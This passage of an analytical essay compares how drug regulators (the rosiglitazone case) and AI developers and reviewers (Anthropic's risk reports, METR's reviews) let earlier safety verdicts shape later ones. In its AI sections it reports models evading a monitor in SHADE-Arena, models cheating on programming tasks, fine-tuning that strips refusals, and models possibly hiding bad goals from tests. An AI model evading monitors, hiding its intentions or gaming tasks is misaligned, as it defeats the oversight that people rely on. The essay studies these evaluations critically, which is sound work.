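In 2010 the offices reassessed the drug using the final results of a large trial, an updated meta-analysis by Nissen and Wolski, and a new study by Graham of patients in ordinary care. Pouwels and van Grootheest found that neither office changed its view. According to RPM Report's *Regulating in Real Time*, John Jenkins, who headed the Office of New Drugs, recommended against any new restrictions but was overruled. Woodcock left the drug on the market but heavily restricted it, which Pink Sheet's *Anatomy Of The Avandia Decision* (2010) described as a compromise between the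 two offices.

Anchoring may not explain why the two offices repeated their own verdicts after three years of new research. Pouwels and van Grootheest argue that the research left the uncertainty about the drug's heart risk roughly where it was in 2007, and if so, neither office had much reason to change its verdict. The offices also disagreed about how likely a harm must be to justify withdrawing a drug, which more data might never settle. The safety office accepted in 2007 that the harm was unproven, but argued that such a serious risk justified withdrawal anyway. Suppose both offices put the chance of a real harm at 30%, but one would withdraw a drug at 25% and the other only at 40%. Each could read every new study correctly and still repeat its earlier verdict for years.

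Pouwels and van Grootheest use the case to support a proposal by Silvio Garattini, who sat on the European committee, to separate drug approval from safety monitoring. They argue that rosiglitazone would have left the American market in 2007 if the safety office had held the power to decide. That is probably true, but it supports separation only if withdrawal in 2007 would have been right, which later evidence made less certain. A safety office may also have its own bias, because it is held responsible more for harms it misses than for patients who go without a useful drug.

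The outside advisers moved further than the two offices. I.M. Matters' *FDA panel divided on rosiglitazone* (2010) reported that in July 2010, 12 of the 33 panel members voted for withdrawal, ten for restrictions with stronger warnings, seven for stronger warnings alone, and three for no change. According to Pink Sheet's *Revenge Of The "Brain-Dead Kangaroos"*, many of those who had also voted in 2007 now took a harsher view. Experts can move away from a verdict they gave in public, although these advisers had had three years of bad news about the drug.

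The EMA changed its mind much faster, concluding in March 2010 that rosiglitazone should keep its licence and then suspending the drug that September. New meta-analyses had appeared in between, and another study suggested that the safeguards weren't working well, because some doctors still prescribed the drug to patients whose heart conditions ruled it out. The drug itself hadn't changed, but the EMA's earlier verdict had relied on doctors following the rules. Verdicts on AI models often rely on safeguards in the same way.

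### The RECORD trial and its disputed cases

Much of the American dispute concerned RECORD, a trial that European regulators had required when they approved rosiglitazone because they were unsure about the drug's effects on the heart. The trial randomly assigned 4,447 people with type 2 diabetes to either rosiglitazone plus one standard drug or two standard drugs, and followed them for an average of five and a half years. In the rosiglitazone group, 321 people died of cardiovascular disease or went to hospital with it, compared with 323 in the other group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates in the two groups and equals 1 when there is no difference, was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.16).

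RECORD was an open-label trial, meaning patients and their doctors knew which drug each patient was taking. A committee of specialists who did not know this decided whether each event counted as, for example, a heart attack. But the committee saw only cases reported by people who did know. A doctor who trusted rosiglitazone might have been slower to report a patient's chest pain.

In October 2009 the FDA asked Thomas Marciniak, one of its medical reviewers, to check the trial's cardiovascular cases. The full records ran to hundreds of pages for most patients and 1,438 for one. Marciniak reviewed the files of 549 people, 278 on rosiglitazone and 271 in the comparison group, and told Cohen that 70 of the files had serious problems, which favoured rosiglitazone by four to one. In eight cases nobody had referred a possible event to the committee, and all eight patients were taking rosiglitazone.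 Marciniak calculated that about 15 more heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group would have made the increase in heart attacks statistically significant.

The number of problems is a poor guide to the rest of the trial, because only 100 of the 549 files were a random sample and the classification of the others had already been disputed. Choosing disputed files would raise the number of problems, but it wouldn't obviously make them favour one drug, so the four-to-one ratio is harder to dismiss. However, Marciniak may have known which drug each patient took. Karen Murry Mahoney, a senior medical officer at the FDA, wrote in 2013 that these case reviews were not blinded, according to BioCentury's *FDA considering lifting Avandia REMS* (2013). NEJM's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View of Avandia* (2013) adds that Marciniak appears to have removed the drug names from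 the files and then reviewed the same files. A reviewer who knows the drug and expects a company to have hidden harms could find more problems in one group without intending to mislead.

Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested* reported that Ellis Unger, a senior FDA official, called the evidence of bias "exploratory" at the 2010 hearing. Nancy Geller, a statistician on the panel, said that reclassifying all of the cases in RECORD would be one of the only ways to learn anything from it. When the FDA restricted Avandia that September, it ordered GlaxoSmithKline to commission such a reclassification. MDedge reported that the agency hoped to catch events that had never reached the original committee.

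### The re-adjudication at Duke

Re-adjudication means classifying the same recorded cases a second time, usually with new reviewers. *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues, 2013) describes how the Duke Clinical Research Institute did this for RECORD. Nobody from the company or the original committee served on the new committee. Staff removed the names of the diabetes drugs from every file before the doctors saw it. A computer program searched the trial's database for any sign of a death, heart attack or stroke, and coordinators read the paper forms to find cases it had missed. This search was wider than the original committee's, which had considered only deaths and hospital stays.

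Two doctors then classified each case independently. If they disagreed, at least three doctors discussed it until they reached a consensus. The reviewers applied both RECORD's original definitions and newer ones the FDA was developing. They met with the trial's original leaders to compare the two sets of verdicts only after finishing their own, and neither side changed any.

Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues (2013) put the new results beside the old ones in *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*. The table shows how many people had each outcome on rosiglitazone and in the comparison group, using the original definitions.

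| Outcome | Original committee | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Duke | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 64 v 56 | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 68 v 60 | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) |
| Stroke | 46 v 63 | 0.72 (0.49–1.06) | 50 v 63 | 0.79 (0.54–1.14) |
| Death from cardiovascular or unknown cause | 60 v 71 | 0.84 (0.59–1.18) | 88 v 96 | 0.90 (0.68–1.21) |
| Any of the above | 154 v 165 | 0.93 (0.74–1.15) | 181 v 188 | 0.95 (0.78–1.17) |
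| Death from any cause | 136 v 157 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 139 v 160 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |

The hazard ratios hardly changed. Marciniak had calculated that 15 extra heart attacks on rosiglitazone would change the result. Duke's count rose by four in both the rosiglitazone group and the comparison group. The newer definitions also made little difference, giving a hazard ratio for heart attacks of 1.15.

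But the two committees disagreed about the cause of 52 (21%) of the 251 deaths that both had classified. Duke attributed 184 deaths to cardiovascular or unknown causes, compared with the original committee's 131. Much of the difference came from cancer patients whose last months nobody had documented. The original committee tended to attribute these deaths to cancer, whereas Duke classified the cause as unknown, and the trial's rules grouped unknown causes with cardiovascular ones. This affected both treatment groups about equally, so the comparison between the drugs still held.

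These disagreements also make it unlikely that Duke's doctors simply copied the first committee. They almost certainly knew the trial's published conclusion, and some may have expected to confirm it. But they didn't know who had taken rosiglitazone, so they couldn't use that expectation to decide how to classify a doubtful case. Hiding the treatment therefore gave some protection against anchoring on the earlier overall verdict. Hiding which model produced each transcript could similarly protect reviewers who compare two AI models, but it wouldn't help those who judge a single model.

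### What the confirmation was worth

A new review that reaches the old conclusion is evidence for it, but the strength of that evidence depends on which mistakes the review could have caught. If the original committee had misclassified heart attacks in a way that favoured rosiglitazone, Duke would probably have noticed. But if doctors had never recorded those heart attacks, Duke would have found the same totals as before, so its agreement is almost no evidence against that possibility (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

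Duke tried to collect more information, with little success. It sent 127 queries to the trial's clinics about unexplained deaths and received new data for 23 of them, which changed the recorded cause in seven. Another 70 queries about heart attacks and strokes changed two results, one in each direction. Some clinics had closed, and some countries didn't allow access to old records. The search added 328 person-years of follow-up to a total of 25,833, or a little over 1%. The doctors thought that 35% of the events had too little information for a confident decision by modern standards.

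FDA reviewer Marciniak objected that Duke had relied on data from the people who ran the RECORD trial for GlaxoSmithKline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Avandia review by FDA examines whether dangers were overdrawn* (2013). GlaxoSmithKline also paid for Duke's work, and several of RECORD's original leaders co-wrote the papers about it. Marciniak also attacked Duke's integrity in general, but senior FDA officials rejected that criticism. MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data* reported that Preston Dunnmon, another FDA reviewer, found no convincing evidence that anyone had manipulated the results. But even the reviewers who praised Duke's work agreed that careful analysis could not make up for the trial's open-label design.

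In June 2013 the FDA's advisers voted again on Avandia. Thirteen voted to modify the restrictions, seven to remove them, five to keep them and one to withdraw the drug, according to Healio's *FDA panel in favor of modifying restrictions on Avandia* (2013). In 2010, 12 had voted for withdrawal. Some of the difference may come from changes in who voted. Sixteen of the 33 members from 2010 did not take part in 2013, and by NEJM's rough count most of those 16 had voted to restrict or withdraw the drug.

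The FDA lifted most of the restrictions that November. Woodcock said that "our level of concern is considerably reduced", and the agency stated that RECORD did not confirm the danger suggested by the 2007 meta-analysis, as the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013) reported. That statement is correct, but RECORD doesn't refute the danger, because its confidence interval for heart attacks runs from 20% fewer to 59% more, which includes the 43% increase from the meta-analysis.

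Averaging the results of the meta-analysis and RECORD, weighted by precision, gives a rough estimate of a 28% increase in heart attacks, with an interval that only just excludes no increase. This treats the two sources as equally trustworthy, and the FDA had reasons not to. Most of the trials in the meta-analysis were short, and no committee had checked the heart attacks reported in them. RECORD, however, was open-label. Depending on the weight they gave each source, someone who saw these results in 2013 without knowing about any earlier verdict could reasonably have kept the restrictions or lifted them.

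Nissen called the decision a case of regulatory hubris in the title of *Rosiglitazone* (Nissen, 2013). Whether or not that is fair, the FDA reversed itself with almost no new data. It already had the results of the RECORD trial when it imposed the restrictions in 2010, but it later came to trust the classification of the trial's cases more.

In December 2015 the FDA (2015) ended what remained of its risk programme for rosiglitazone, noting that continued monitoring had found no new safety information. This was weak evidence. American prescriptions had fallen from 5.1 million in 2008 to about 12,600 in 2012, and with so few people taking the drug, regulators would have seen little whether or not it was harmful. A restriction can therefore preserve the uncertainty that led to it, and the same could happen with an AI model that a developer withdraws from general use.

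### Re-examination in Europe

European companies can challenge a negative opinion from the EMA's scientific committee. The EU's 2004 regulation on medicines requires the committee to appoint a different member as rapporteur to lead the re-examination. The committee may consider only the points the company raises and the scientific data available for the first opinion.

These rules come closer than most drug reviews to an experiment on how earlier verdicts affect later ones. Since the evidence stays the same, a changed opinion can't be a response to a new trial. But the review isn't blinded. The new rapporteur who leads it knows the first opinion and has to address it, and the same committee adopts the result.

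The European committee rejected rosiglitazone in October 1999, but the company appealed and the drug was approved the following year. Garattini told Cohen that the committee reversed itself without any new evidence, and that companies that appeal bring in eminent doctors who favour the drug and whom they pay. Respected diabetes specialists urged another member, who remained anonymous, to approve the drug, which had never happened to this member before.

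The committee abandoned its first verdict, possibly for bad reasons. Reviewers' willingness to drop an earlier verdict is of little use if they do so because the company pressures them. An AI developer that disagrees with an outside evaluator could apply similar pressure, especially if the evaluator depends on the developer for access.

The reversal was also only partial. The company had applied to sell rosiglitazone as a first treatment on its own. The committee eventually allowed it only as an addition to other diabetes drugs when those weren't enough, and required two further trials, including RECORD. A simple tally would record this as a refusal that became an approval, even though the approved use differed from the one the company had requested. Any count of how often re-examinations succeed has to deal with cases like this, and it covers only the refusals that companies thought worth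 contesting.

### How much verdicts vary without an anchor

Reviewers also change their verdicts for no particular reason. Estimating how often this happens requires having reviewers judge the same cases twice without seeing their earlier answers.

In 2008, Rochon and colleagues tested how consistently reviewers judged whether medicines had caused suspected liver injuries. Three reviewers independently scored 40 cases using a standard checklist that adds up points for and against the drug as the cause. At least five months later, they scored the same cases again. They gave exactly the same score only 26% of the time, and some scores differed by seven or eight points. Grouping the scores into five broad categories made the reviewers only slightly more consistent. The pathologists who gave the same diagnosis on 67% of their second readings were more consistent, although a diagnosis is a coarser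 measure than a score.

Duke also checked its own consistency by having committees of at least three doctors review a random sample of its cases again, without knowing what their colleagues had decided. Among 100 suspected heart attacks and strokes, the two reviews disagreed only once about whether the event had happened. This is limited evidence of consistency, because most of the suspected events were clearly not heart attacks or strokes. Duke confirmed only 256 of 1,896, so a reviewer who always answered "no" would have matched its verdicts about 86% of the time.

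Causes of death were harder to judge. The committees changed two out of 25 (8%), both from sudden cardiac death to an unknown cause. Neither change would have affected the trial's totals, since both categories counted as cardiovascular. Duke and the original committee had disagreed on 21%, but the sample of 25 is too small to conclude that a new team changes more verdicts than the old one does. The committees' true rate of change could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%.

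Both changes came from the first ten deaths the committees checked, and the remaining 15 produced none. Duke's procedure allowed for retraining after each check, so the doctors may have become more consistent, or the difference may be due to chance.

Because of this background variation, a very low rate of change doesn't necessarily mean the reviewers are reliable. They may have known the old verdicts, like the firearms examiners who rarely disagreed once they had seen a colleague's conclusion.

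### Why reversal rates cannot measure anchoring

How often regulators reverse their approvals depends at least as much on the cases as on the reviewers, so a low reversal rate is not a reliable sign of anchoring. Suppose two agencies each review 100 approved drugs. At the first, new evidence justifies withdrawing 20 drugs, and the reviewers withdraw all 20. At the second, new evidence justifies withdrawing 40, but the reviewers stay too close to the original approvals and withdraw only 20. Both agencies have a reversal rate of 20%, even though only the second agency's reviewers anchored on the earlier decisions.

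Telling them apart requires working out what the evidence justified in each case. For rosiglitazone, experts at the same agency with the same data have disagreed about this for years.

Regulators reopen a drug's case when something alarming turns up. Later studies then tend to look more reassuring, because alarming results are often partly due to chance. The estimated increase in heart attacks with rosiglitazone was 43% in the meta-analysis that prompted the 2007 review, and 13% in Duke's version of the RECORD trial. That drop could be due to chance or to a real difference between the trials. Either way, an agency that returns to its original verdict may be responding to the new evidence rather than anchoring on its earlier decision.

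Anchoring can also affect a review that reverses the earlier verdict. New evidence arrives between most drug reviews, and if enough of it builds up, anchoring only delays the right decision. A table of outcomes would show the reversal but not the delay. Dates would help only if someone could tell when the evidence became strong enough to justify the reversal.

Even the number of reversals for a single drug is debatable. The FDA approved rosiglitazone, warned about it, restricted it, lifted most of the restrictions and then ended the rest of its risk-management programme for the drug. One could count a single reversal in 2013, one in 2010 and another in 2013, or none, since the drug never left the American market. Reversals by AI developers would be no easier to count, because a company can add a safeguard and still leave a model's risk rating at "low".

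Random sampling would remove part of the difficulty. Duke drew its consistency checks at random from all the cases it had classified, whereas most of the files Marciniak chose were already in dispute. Each year, a regulator could likewise pick at random a few approved drugs that nobody was worried about, freeze the evidence on a given day, and tell only one of two groups of reviewers the agency's current position. Only a minority of drugs are so famous that the verdict would be hard to hide.

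## AI models reassessed after updates, fine-tuning and new scaffolds

An AI model, unlike a drug, often changes between reviews, so how far an earlier verdict still applies depends on how much those changes affect safety.

### How much fine-tuning changes a safety score

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, on two ordinary question-and-answer datasets, using versions without any questions about safety. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices. They saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data, gave each copy 440 requests that a safe model should refuse, and used an AI judge to count how many it fulfilled.

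Every combination fulfilled substantially more of these requests after fine-tuning than before, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. In the most extreme case, the Meta model fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the requests after four passes through the same data, depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. A developer whose limit lay between those two figures would have approved one copy and rejected the other, even though both were fine-tuned the same way apart from the seed. Results also varied between repeated tests of a single copy, and they varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals.

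The content of the training data seems to matter more than the training process. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the human answers with answers that the Meta model had written, the model's safety declined much less, and with one of the collections it improved after the first pass. A rule based only on the size of an update would treat these two kinds of training alike.

*SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for this kind of testing, compared 16 fine-tuned models with their originals on seven sets of test requests. After one pass through harmless data, 15 of the 16 refused less often. The largest drop was 64.5 percentage points, while one model trained on computer code was almost unchanged. The paper recommends measuring every version a developer deploys, because the subject of the training data poorly predicts the damage.

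A larger experiment found a more mixed pattern. For *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on five datasets with various settings, producing 400 versions. On tasks with checkable answers, harmful responses generally became more common during the first two passes through the data and then less common. By the last pass, only the smallest model was more harmful on average than at the start. The two largest were about as safe as before, and the fourth had become safer. The last versions were usually also the best at their tasks, so people would be most likely to use them.

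This may partly explain why *SafeTune*, which tested models after a single pass, found a decline in nearly all of them, but it doesn't explain why Fraser's models stayed worse through all five passes. The two experiments used different training data and counted different things, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues show that the choice of measure can change the conclusion. In their study, one AI judge checked whether a model had complied with a request and another checked whether its answer was harmful, and the two did not always agree.

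Some of the apparent damage to safety came from misclassified answers. Models trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous information. The judge classified many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone commit a crime. A reviewer who kept the earlier verdict despite such a score would have been right to do so, but possibly because of anchoring rather than because they had noticed the error.

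Most of this evidence comes from small open models. A company updating its own best model can include safety training in the update, and may get much better results. But the experiments show that an earlier verdict is a weak guide to a fine-tuned model's safety, and that a single new test may not be a reliable replacement.

### The same model with different software around it

A new scaffold can change a safety result without further training. For example, Anthropic (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 on SHADE-Arena for its first risk report. In this test, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a second model that monitors it. Anthropic varied whether the model could reason before acting and whether the monitor could see that reasoning. The table shows how often each model completed the side task undetected.

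| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor sees the reasoning | 11% | 0% |
| No separate reasoning | 11% | 17% |
| Reasoning in a hidden scratchpad | 16% | 26% |

Opus 4 looked less dangerous than the older Sonnet 3.7 when the monitor could see the models' reasoning, because it kept mentioning the side task despite clear instructions not to. It looked more dangerous when the scratchpad was hidden. A reviewer who ran only one version of the test could have judged the new model either an improvement or a step backwards. Anthropic considered the hidden scratchpad artificially easy and all of the rates low. But Opus 4's rate of zero applies only where a monitor reads its reasoning, and a later scaffold might not provide that.

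Scaffolds can also make a model more capable. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR thought a very expensive scaffold might make the model reliable at many software tasks of an hour or more, for example by running it 1,000 times and choosing the most common answer. METR didn't consider this strong evidence of danger, because such a scaffold would be impractical and serious sabotage would probably require far more skill. But if running a model becomes cheaper, a verdict that relies on scaffolds being too expensive can become outdated even if the model hasn't changed.

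### Rules for carrying a verdict over

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets conditions for carrying an earlier safety verdict over to a new model. Under the version published in July 2025, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been fully assessed. Roughly, the new model must score no higher on quick tests of dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the developer must know of no change that would materially raise the risk. The developer can then skip some of the usual work, including independent outside evaluation.

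This rule is sensible if the scores are stable. But the random seed changed the scores of Fraser's models by up to nine percentage points, although those tests measured willingness to help with harmful requests rather than capability. Results can also depend on the set-up. In SHADE-Arena, Opus 4 would have met such a condition in one set-up and failed it in the other two.

California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The act sets no threshold for substantial modification, but large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide. The company that reached the earlier verdict therefore has considerable influence over whether that verdict still applies.

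Anthropic has used a simpler trigger. According to its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, the company had promised such a report for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. A reassessment then starts automatically, like the five-year reviews the Institute of Medicine wanted for new drugs.

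The company's first risk report had taken the opposite approach. It listed 13 conditions under which its verdict on Opus 4 would also cover later models, and for each it described something that would cast doubt on the verdict. One was a new method, such as a better scaffold, that let a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on any of the sabotage tests. Another was using a model where fewer than 25 technical staff could see what it was doing, which could happen if the company changed how it used the model.

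Two of the conditions limited how much a new model could improve, but they used different starting points. One allowed up to five times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as the previous model covered by the report. A developer could triple the amount three times in a row without breaking this limit, even though the last model would have had 27 times as much as the first. The other condition allowed less than about three months of progress in reasoning ability beyond Opus 4, at the pace of early 2025. It would probably have stopped such a series, because it compared every new model with Opus 4.

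Anthropic acknowledged that even a little fine-tuning can significantly affect a model's behaviour, and expected nearly all new models to need fresh tests. It made an exception for small "patches" that used less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and were not expected to change the model's alignment. The 5% limit is easy to check but gives little protection by itself. Fraser and colleagues cite a study in which 340 harmful examples were enough to remove GPT-4's safeguards. The exception therefore depends mostly on the developer's expectations, and a developer that has just judged the model safe may be too ready to expect no change.

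### The first verdict and the models it covered

Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them are a rare public record of the same two organisations judging a series of models. The table lists Anthropic's main verdicts.

| Report | Main models | Risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by the model | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Sabotage by the model | Very low but not negligible |
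| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 and less capable models | Automated research | Very low |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Misaligned behaviour | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Misaligned behaviour | Low |
| August 2026 | Models as of 15 July | Automated research | Low |

Anthropic had already released three newer models when it finished the first report. It decided that the report's verdict covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. For six of the 13 conditions, its whole case for including Opus 4.1 is one sentence stating that the model's release changes nothing. Such a short case is easier to defend for several of the six, which concern matters outside the model, such as whether a major government relies heavily on Claude. Anthropic had also run a shorter set of alignment tests on Opus 4.1 and found no major new reason for concern.

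Anthropic left Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 out of the report, which is a sign against anchoring. It wrote that both were more aware of being tested and that Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, so the report would need at least minor revisions to cover them. It could instead have argued that they were close relatives of a model it had just judged safe.

METR agreed with the verdict, and with extending it to Opus 4.1 and any later model that met the conditions. It mainly worried that Opus 4 might have learned to pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without writing anything suspicious in its reasoning. It thought this unlikely, partly because of experience with previous models, so METR, the outside reviewer, was also relying on earlier verdicts to some extent.

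The review also changed one of the factual claims behind the verdict. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report but kept the verdict.

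Anchoring could explain why the verdict stayed the same after one of the reasons for it weakened, but Anthropic also relied on Opus 4's limited abilities, which this discovery did not affect. The risk may have risen slightly and still been "very low". Readers can't tell whether it rose, because Anthropic wrote that it did not understand the possible routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise probability.

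### The argument that Opus 4.6 resembled Opus 4.5

The next report relied more openly on an earlier model. Anthropic argued that people had used Opus 4.5 so widely, including for important work, that warning signs would probably have appeared if it had been pursuing dangerous goals. It concluded that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have such goals either, because its training and capabilities were "sufficiently similar". Anthropic added that this argument could not show in advance that all future models are safe. It works only when the previous model is similar to the new one, is not much less capable, and has a clean record.

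METR's objection, that the changes in scale and training might be too large for this, rested partly on its own measurements. While estimating how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably more than twice as often as its predecessor. METR warned that neither comparison was rigorous, partly because it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. Cheating on a programming task is also very different from planning a catastrophe, but such a large difference in one kind of bad behaviour makes it harder to assume that the models are alike in others.

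A series of such arguments can be weaker than any one of them, even when each is reasonable. In the first report, Anthropic had compared Opus 4 with Sonnet 3.7 in much the same way. Suppose each new model has a 95% chance (an invented figure) of being as safe as the one before. After five new models, the chance that each was as safe as its predecessor is about 77%. New tests of each model can restore the lost confidence, and Anthropic does run them, but reviewers may read the results less critically because the previous model turned out well.

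METR agreed less fully with Anthropic's risk assessment in its second review than in its first. In October 2025 it agreed that each of the nine routes to catastrophe Anthropic had considered added little risk. In March 2026 it agreed on five of eight routes and "mostly" agreed on the other three. It was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. In both reviews, METR agreed that the overall risk was very low.

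This is roughly what one would see whether METR had anchored on the earlier conclusion or the conclusion had enough other support. METR took into account the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, and none of its doubts seemed serious enough to overturn the verdict. The marks don't show how close METR came to a different conclusion.

Anthropic also revised the report while METR was reviewing it. METR started in February and sent a draft review two weeks later. It then received the revised report and, in response, removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR may have removed them because Anthropic had improved the argument, or because METR had become used to the argument after weeks of discussion. The published explanations suggest that the argument had improved in at least some cases. For example, METR dropped one minor issue after Anthropic supplied a result missing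 from the first version.

New information didn't always make METR more favourable. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing suspicious side tasks. It later told METR that the experiments had flaws and that the model was probably worse at this than the report suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that result. A reviewer who wanted only to confirm the verdict would have stopped there, but METR also became slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had problems nobody had noticed.

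Knowing the earlier review also helped METR find a gap. The 2025 report had included the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, and METR asked Anthropic to add it. A reviewer who had never seen that report might not have noticed that the condition was missing.

### When the previous model does the checking

Earlier verdicts can also affect a reassessment when a previously assessed model helps carry it out. To check whether the training of Opus 4.6 might have encouraged it to seek power, Anthropic had Opus 4.5 examine the training tasks and rate each one from 0 to 100. No rating exceeded 18. Opus 4.5 also did most of the grading in tests of whether Opus 4.6, when acting as a monitor, would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself.

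If the review of Opus 4.5 had missed a flaw that made it too lenient, the same flaw could have made Opus 4.6 look safer than it was. In its first report, Anthropic partly justified this kind of reliance by noting that the older model had behaved as expected in real use, but it placed more trust in dozens of hours of human checking.

The previous model is a practical choice because people can't read all of this material and letting the new model grade itself would be worse. METR recommended using several different models for important checks, ideally with people verifying some of the results. METR also learned that the ratings had failed for 4% of the training tasks. Anthropic had people look at those tasks, which seemed no more worrying than the rest.

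### A survey in which five people changed their answers

To decide whether Opus 4.6 could do the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on its own staff. It asked 16 of them whether the model, given better scaffolding and tools, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The risk report stated that none of them believed it could. But METR pointed out that, according to Anthropic's system card for the model, three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

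The share of positive answers fell from 31% at first to 0% at the end. When the grant reviewers in Teplitskiy's experiment had to reconsider their scores without new information, none of the 30 reviews changed. Something in Anthropic's follow-up must have been more persuasive than a simple request to think again.

The follow-up may have explained the question better. "Drop-in replacement" is a demanding standard, and someone impressed by the model might say yes without considering whether it could do every part of the job. If the follow-up made this clear, the second answers were better than the first. But METR thought that singling out people who had answered positively might have pressured them to change their minds. Without a detailed description of the follow-up, it was very uncertain how much this mattered.

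METR mentions no follow-up with the 11 people who had said no. If the question was confusing, some of them may have misunderstood it too. Checking only the positive answers removes mistakes that overstate a model's capability but keeps those that understate it. This shifts the result towards "no" even if everyone involved is honest and under no pressure.

This isn't clear evidence of anchoring. The five people abandoned their own earlier answers, and METR doesn't report that anyone reminded them of the company's verdict on a previous model. Anthropic may have treated the positive answers as mistakes because it already expected the model to fall short, or it may have followed them up because they were the worrying ones.

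The survey would have been weak evidence even if all 16 people had said no from the start. If they were a random sample, as many as 17% of the staff could still have thought otherwise. METR rated the wording about the survey as a minor issue. It considered the dependence on the survey more serious, because asking 16 employees would not reliably reveal a dangerous new ability, and it recommended proper tests instead.

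### A conclusion that outlived its evidence

In May 2026 METR also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report on whether its models could automate research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low. METR found the evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the report to go on.

Much of the problem was again a staff survey. METR objected to its size, framing and coarse answer options, and noted its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This error was small, but like the one-sided follow-up, it made the model look less capable. Two such cases are too few to show a pattern, but an outside reviewer should look for errors that repeatedly favour the existing verdict.

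METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion. It explained that evidence since the model's release suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research by itself in the most important fields. METR's own tests supported this, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of these fields.

To an outsider, this looks like a reviewer rejecting the argument for a verdict and then finding another reason to keep it. But by May people had been using the model for about three months, and it would have been wrong to ignore what happened in that time. METR's tests are also direct evidence about the model. The lack of public reports is weaker evidence, because a company that had automated some of its research might keep quiet about it.

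Anthropic needed a justified verdict in February, when people began to use the model and the later evidence didn't exist yet. By METR's account, the report did not provide one. Because the conclusion held up, a similar argument may look more convincing next time than it should. METR seems to have seen this risk, since it treated the report as inadequate even though it agreed with the result. It also recommended that readers rely on its review of the original version of the report rather than the updated one.

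METR had another objection, which became more important later. Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI could fully automate research, but METR thought AI might substantially speed up research, and so add to the danger, well before then.

### A higher rating and a threshold that may have been crossed

Anthropic's verdicts began to change in April 2026. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept the overall risk at "very low" but added that it was higher than for previous models. It also admitted errors that would show too little rigour if the model were more capable, and wrote that it would need to speed up its work on reducing risks.

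In August Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The increase is the strongest sign in the series that Anthropic was willing to abandon an earlier verdict, because a higher rating brings unwelcome attention to a company that sells the models.

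The ratings are less useful for judging how far Anthropic moved from its earlier verdicts. The August report was mainly about Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos. A higher rating for more powerful models doesn't mean that Anthropic changed its mind about the old ones. In its 2025 report, the company had already predicted that near-future models might be able to defeat some of its tests and safeguards, so it expected the risk to rise. The small steps from "very low" to "very low, but higher" and then to "low" could reflect either evidence that arrived gradually or anchoring on each previous rating.

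Anthropic's August report also kept the argument from earlier models. It gave four reasons to think that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. Anthropic judged that its experience with previous models made such misalignment "unlikely", and gave its tests of the current models the same weight. The other two reasons, both about training, each made it "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic may be right to value its record this highly, given how many people have used its models. But if the current models can defeat tests that earlier ones could not, both the clean record and the test results are less reassuring.

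In November, METR found that the models in use on 15 July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. This is the clearest case in the series of METR disagreeing with one of Anthropic's judgments while accepting its overall verdict.

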